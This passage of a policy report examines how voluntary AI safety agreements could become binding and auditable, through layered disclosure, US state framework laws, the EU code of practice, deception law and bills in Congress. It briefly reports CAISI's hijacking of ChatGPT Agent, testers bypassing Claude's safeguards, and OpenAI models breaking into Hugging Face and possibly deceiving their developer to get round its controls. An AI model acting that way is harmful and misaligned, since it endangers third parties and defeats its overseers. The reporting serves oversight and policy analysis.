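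Two other British bodies can see more. The National Audit Office has a legal right to departments' documents and reports to Parliament, although it may not question the merits of a policy. It could establish what DSIT spent on the OpenAI memorandum and what the department got for it. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses, can read secret material from GCHQ and the other agencies. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports, but each published report must state whether he has done so. Readers therefore know when something is missing, which the METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI could not tell its readers in detail.

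### Layered disclosure

The GAO's choice of what to publish suggests a general method in which the public gets a summary, overseers with security clearance get a fuller version, and only the parties have the complete record. This keeps particular details secret without hiding the whole agreement.

METR already works roughly this way with companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, let the developers approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then published its own assessment. In March 2026 METR (2026) also received the full text of an Anthropic risk report and judged, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for the redactions. For a similar review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews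 with key employees. The method benefits the public only if the person who has read the fuller version can say publicly that the summary misleads.

CAISI's agreement with OpenAI, which dates from the August 2024 memorandum, is a good test case, because part of the work under it is public. Under layered disclosure, its records might divide like this:

| Record | Public | Cleared overseers | CAISI and OpenAI |
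|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Text without security arrangements | Full text | Full text and correspondence |
| Handover of models | Dates, after each release | Dates as they happen | Delivery logs |
| Flaws | Number, severity and repair dates, after repair | Description of each flaw | The working attack |
| Test results | Overall level in each subject | Full scores | Questions and answers |
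| Disputes | Number of refused requests and unrepaired flaws | Reasons on both sides | Correspondence |

The row on flaws looks workable, because OpenAI has done something close to it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. Readers learned how serious the problem was without getting instructions for the attack.

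Overseers can publish scores too. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 36 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. They also reported that testers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic publicly welcomed the evaluation, so at least one developer has accepted an unflattering result.

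The weak point is disclosure of when developers hand over models for testing. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had "early access" to ChatGPT Agent but not how early, so outsiders cannot tell how long the testers had. Once a model is released, publishing its handover date would not reveal launch plans. Publishing these dates would also show which models never went to CAISI, and a company might resist that more than any disclosure about flaws.

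Someone also has to write the summary. CAISI has been under orders since June not to publish its assessments of American models, and OpenAI would naturally prefer to describe problems that it has fixed. The Commerce Department's inspector general could check a summary against the full record, much as METR checked Anthropic's redactions, and certify it. Giving more people access to the record raises the risk of a leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Letting a few cleared officials read documents in a government building is less risky, and CAISI's testers already handle the models themselves.

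Disclosure would not make the agreement binding. OpenAI could end its cooperation in response to an embarrassing summary, and CAISI would then have nothing to summarise. The two sides would do better to agree on what they will publish before testing starts on the next model, while neither knows the result.

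## Laws that can make agreed terms enforceable

OpenAI could end its cooperation with CAISI at any time because no law requires it to continue. Legislators can give promises legal force without negotiating an agreement. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. European Union law sets broad duties, and companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary code. Older laws against misleading the public may also apply to a company that breaks a pledge. Statutes already make mitigation agreements and the conditions on chip subsidies enforceable in a similar way.

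### Making companies follow their own plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer is large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of model weights.

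If the company that promised testers every new model thirty days early writes that promise into its framework, delivering a model only ten days before release breaks state law, whether or not its letter to the testers was an enforceable contract. The state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so the testers still have no remedy of their own. But enforcing the promise no longer requires that the company received something in exchange, that the twenty missing days have a dollar value, or that an official with the authority to sign agreed to it.

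The company also controls how long the duty lasts, because it can delete the promise as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly pointed out that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose, so a company need not make the promise at all. A developer can also keep its stricter promises outside that framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework to comply with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the commitment to pause, as a separate voluntary document.

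The penalty is small for companies of this size. At its May 2026 rate, Anthropic would bring in $1 million in about eleven minutes. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, and this could matter more than the cap. A court might count one for each late model or one for each day.

An early dispute shows how hard it can be to prove a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, and didn't think this one could. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, saw no ambiguity in the text. Fortune (2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice and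 be honest about it. A judge would have to interpret the framework much like a contract, except that OpenAI alone wrote it.

New York and Illinois built on the Californian text. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's law closely, but it requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording gives the state's attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*,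 also known as SB 315, adds a yearly audit. It passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
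| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Closed to records requests | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, employees' reports | Incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
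| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a permit, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and officials don't assess the model before accepting it.

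### What the state laws let outsiders check

When a large developer releases a new frontier model in any of the three states, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The laws don't define a third-party evaluator, but the term could reasonably include CAISI or UK AISI. If it does, readers could learn whether government testers had seen a particular model. Neither government lists the models its testers have seen. The developer doesn't have to name the testers or say when they received the model, so readers still couldn't check whether it had kept a thirty-day promise.

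Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The description resembles an entry in a Vaughn index, but no judge reviews it unless the attorney general sues.

Outsiders will learn little about individual accidents. Companies report them to a state office that publishes only anonymous annual totals, and the reports are closed to records requests. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's models caused no harm on that scale when they broke into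 Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the models had also deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Employees may be a better source of evidence. In California and Illinois, developers may not stop staff who manage these risks from reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. A company could restrict what its engineers tell an embedded evaluator, but it could not block these reports. New York's act has no such section.

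California's law also doesn't apply where it directly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a classified contract required a developer to deliver a model by a date that left too little time to finish the tests in its public framework, the company could argue that the contract excused it from those tests, and the public couldn't read the contract to check whether the conflict was real. The Illinois act contains no such clause.

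### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's requirement for a yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has substantially complied with its framework and its publication duties. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

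The rule on financial interests is stricter than anything in the White House Accord, but the act doesn't define the term. It clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it would stop an audit firm from selling consulting services to a client it audits, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The company may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, which protects secrets but makes a disputed finding harder to document.

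Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials receive the redacted copy too, and the act lets the developer redact the report even when they ask for it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers have discretion over the redactions and that the act doesn't define the "internal controls" the auditor must assess. An attorney general who suspected that a developer had hidden a bad finding could seek the full text in an investigation. The developer must keep that text while the model is in use and for five years after, so it should still exist.

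The auditor checks whether the company followed its plan and doesn't have to judge whether the plan is adequate. A company that promised to give testers a model one day before release could pass the audit every year.

### The European Union's code of practice

In the European Union, a company's promises are backed by legal duties that apply even if it promises nothing. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that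 were on the market before August 2025.

The Act doesn't specify what adequate testing involves, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Companies that haven't signed have the same duties but must prove in some other way that they meet them.

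The Commission doesn't fine a signatory solely for breaking a term of the code. Officials can demand documents, test the model themselves or appoint experts to do it, and then decide whether the company has breached the Act. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of its reported 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, more than a hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which no American state can do under the three framework laws.

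The Act also lets the Commission turn a developer's promise into a duty. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can first hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to take certain measures, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and close the matter. Breaking the promise can then lead to a fine. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department after the June export order had a similar origin, but no published decision records their exact terms.

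The European system is easier for officials to audit than for the public. Under the code, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each new model by about the time the model goes on sale. It has to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. Californians are entitled to see more than Europeans, although California's attorney general can do less than the AI Office to act on what the public finds.

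### When a broken promise misleads the public

General laws against deception can apply to a pledge that no AI law covers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The best precedent is its enforcement of companies' privacy promises. Facebook broke promises about users' data and accepted an FTC order, made final in 2012, that required it to keep such promises. After the FTC found that Facebook had broken the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

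In that case, a voluntary promise became binding only after the first breach, and the large penalty came after the second. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main method of recovering consumers' money in court. If a release endangers people, a penalty after the second breach comes too late. Enforcement also depends on the FTC choosing to bring a case, because nobody else can sue under its statute.

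States have their own versions of this law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" in violation of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office had already served a subpoena on the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can produce internal test records that a public records request can't, because public records laws don't apply to private companies.

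Courts can also order a company to change its conduct, not just pay money. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted it, general law would impose something like the Accord's auditor clause, and a court could enforce it. Neither state has won yet, and much of Bonta's case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so that case may end without a ruling on broken promises.

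A company's statements about its own conduct can lead to a lawsuit. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike under California's unfair-practices law over the company's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's highest court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Voters narrowed the law in 2004, and today only someone who has lost money or property can bring such a case privately.

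Deception law applies only to conduct that misleads, which limits its use here. The Accord mostly records what its signatories "believe" companies "should" do, so a plaintiff would have to prove that an executive didn't hold the belief. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February, isn't misleading anyone about the future. A term in a secret agreement can't mislead customers who have never heard of it, so deception law is least useful for agreements that outsiders can't read. EU consumer law makes some of these limits explicit. Breaking a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if the trader has told consumers it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm, "not aspirational", and verifiable. Britain adopted the same rule in 2008.

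The three state AI laws fill part of the gap. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. They do not require proof that a customer relied on the statement. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

### Bills in Congress

No American law yet requires federal review of new AI models. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but an order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, so the bills' effect on the states matters as much as the new duties they would create.

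The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, is the most detailed of these measures. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, describes its tiers. Large developers would publish a framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they followed it. The largest would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework, followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. This top tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verification requirement would close the gap in the Illinois law, under which a company can pass by following a poor plan.

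The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan had revised the bill by December, when Transformer compared it with two Senate proposals, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. In October, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress.

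| Proposal | Who could block a release | Where the evidence would come from | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, for an imminent catastrophic risk in the July text | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits and licensed verifiers in the July text | July text would have replaced the three state laws; revised text keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator, which would have to approve an advanced model first | Government-run evaluation system | Keeps stronger laws |
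| SAFE AI Act | A Commerce regulator | Government evaluators inside the companies | Keeps stronger laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no licence | Would override some; Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording |

The MONITOR Act would change the balance of power the most. It would make a company wait for approval, whereas under the other texts the government has to find a danger and act before the company does. A refusal would also normally come with reasons that a court could review. Anthropic had no such procedure when the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off its models in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner has also proposed mandatory review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, wants the same for the most advanced models and has argued that third-party audits are not enough.

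The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would then have a legal remedy without having signed a contract. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that a developer's ability to shut down a model depends on who is running it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a smaller bill that WLRN also describes, deals with this gap. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or cutting off users.

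The FRONTIER Act has the clearest public disclosure requirements. Evaluators inside a company would see far more, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings. An approval system could have the same weakness, since a regulator can announce that it has approved a model without releasing the test results.

None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and Trump could still veto them.

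### Objections to binding rules, and the replies

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that nobody can write perfect rules that never need to change. Fathom (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act because it would fix the goal in law and let competing verifiers improve their methods. The state laws avoid rigidity more simply, by letting each company write and update its own rules. But a company that can be sued for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that vagueness helps. New York's demand for detail reduces that incentive, and a verifier who judges whether the plan is adequate would reduce it further.

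Strict rules may also favour the largest companies. The amuse on X newsletter compares the FRONTIER Act to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. It cites a *Washington Examiner* report that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the bill. But the licensing duty would apply only to the largest developers, not to start-ups, and the Government Accountability Office would have to study the market for verifiers every year. It would be harder to prevent a small group of verifiers from growing too close to a few clients. METR, Apollo and the others already depend on a few developers for access.

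A regulator with strong powers could still be weak in practice. State offices will need staff who understand the models, and New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost, which at least spares the offices a yearly budget fight. A federal regulator in the Commerce Department would be part of the same department that took down CAISI's announcement and did not answer oversight letters. A statute can protect the regulator with fixed terms for its leaders, deadlines and a duty to publish, but the same officials would still appoint those leaders.

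The legal threshold for intervention may matter more than the budget. Anthropic could not clearly tell from its own tests whether its models were dangerous, so a regulator will rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to let officials press companies to fix gaps earlier, and there is a strong case for that. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would also have to persuade a judge.

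Companies might share less if disclosure could lead to a penalty. The state laws are meant to limit this by exempting incident reports from public records requests and protecting companies that make honest mistakes in public statements. Legislators could also reward companies for signing an agreement instead of punishing them for a breach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A qualifying agreement with a federal agency, or a promise to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, would also meet those conditions. This would give companies a strong reason to sign. But someone injured by a model could lose a lawsuit because of an agreement whose text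 was never published, so any such shield should depend on publishing the terms.

Waiting also has drawbacks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years, and Calvin argued that it could have helped prevent incidents like this summer's. Encode had campaigned for the bill. An audit might have missed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, but the state would have had an auditor's report to compare with what happened.

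### The routes compared

A statute can't make an agreement public or precise by itself, so each route has a weak point on one of the two tests.

| Route | Binding? | Auditable? | Main way to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York framework laws | Yes, for the company's own published plan | Partly; plans and release reports are public, incident reports are not | Promise little, or rewrite the plan |
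| Illinois law, from 2028 | Yes, for the plan and the yearly audit | Better; an outsider checks, and the public gets a redacted report | Follow a weak plan |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is; the code helps show compliance | Mainly by the AI Office, with limited summaries for the public | Argue that other measures meet the duty |
| Law on deceptive statements | Only for firm public claims | Only if the pledge is public and evidence of a breach comes out | Use vague words, withdraw the pledge openly or keep the terms secret |
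| Bills in Congress | Would be, if passed | Depends on what evaluators and regulators may publish | None is law |
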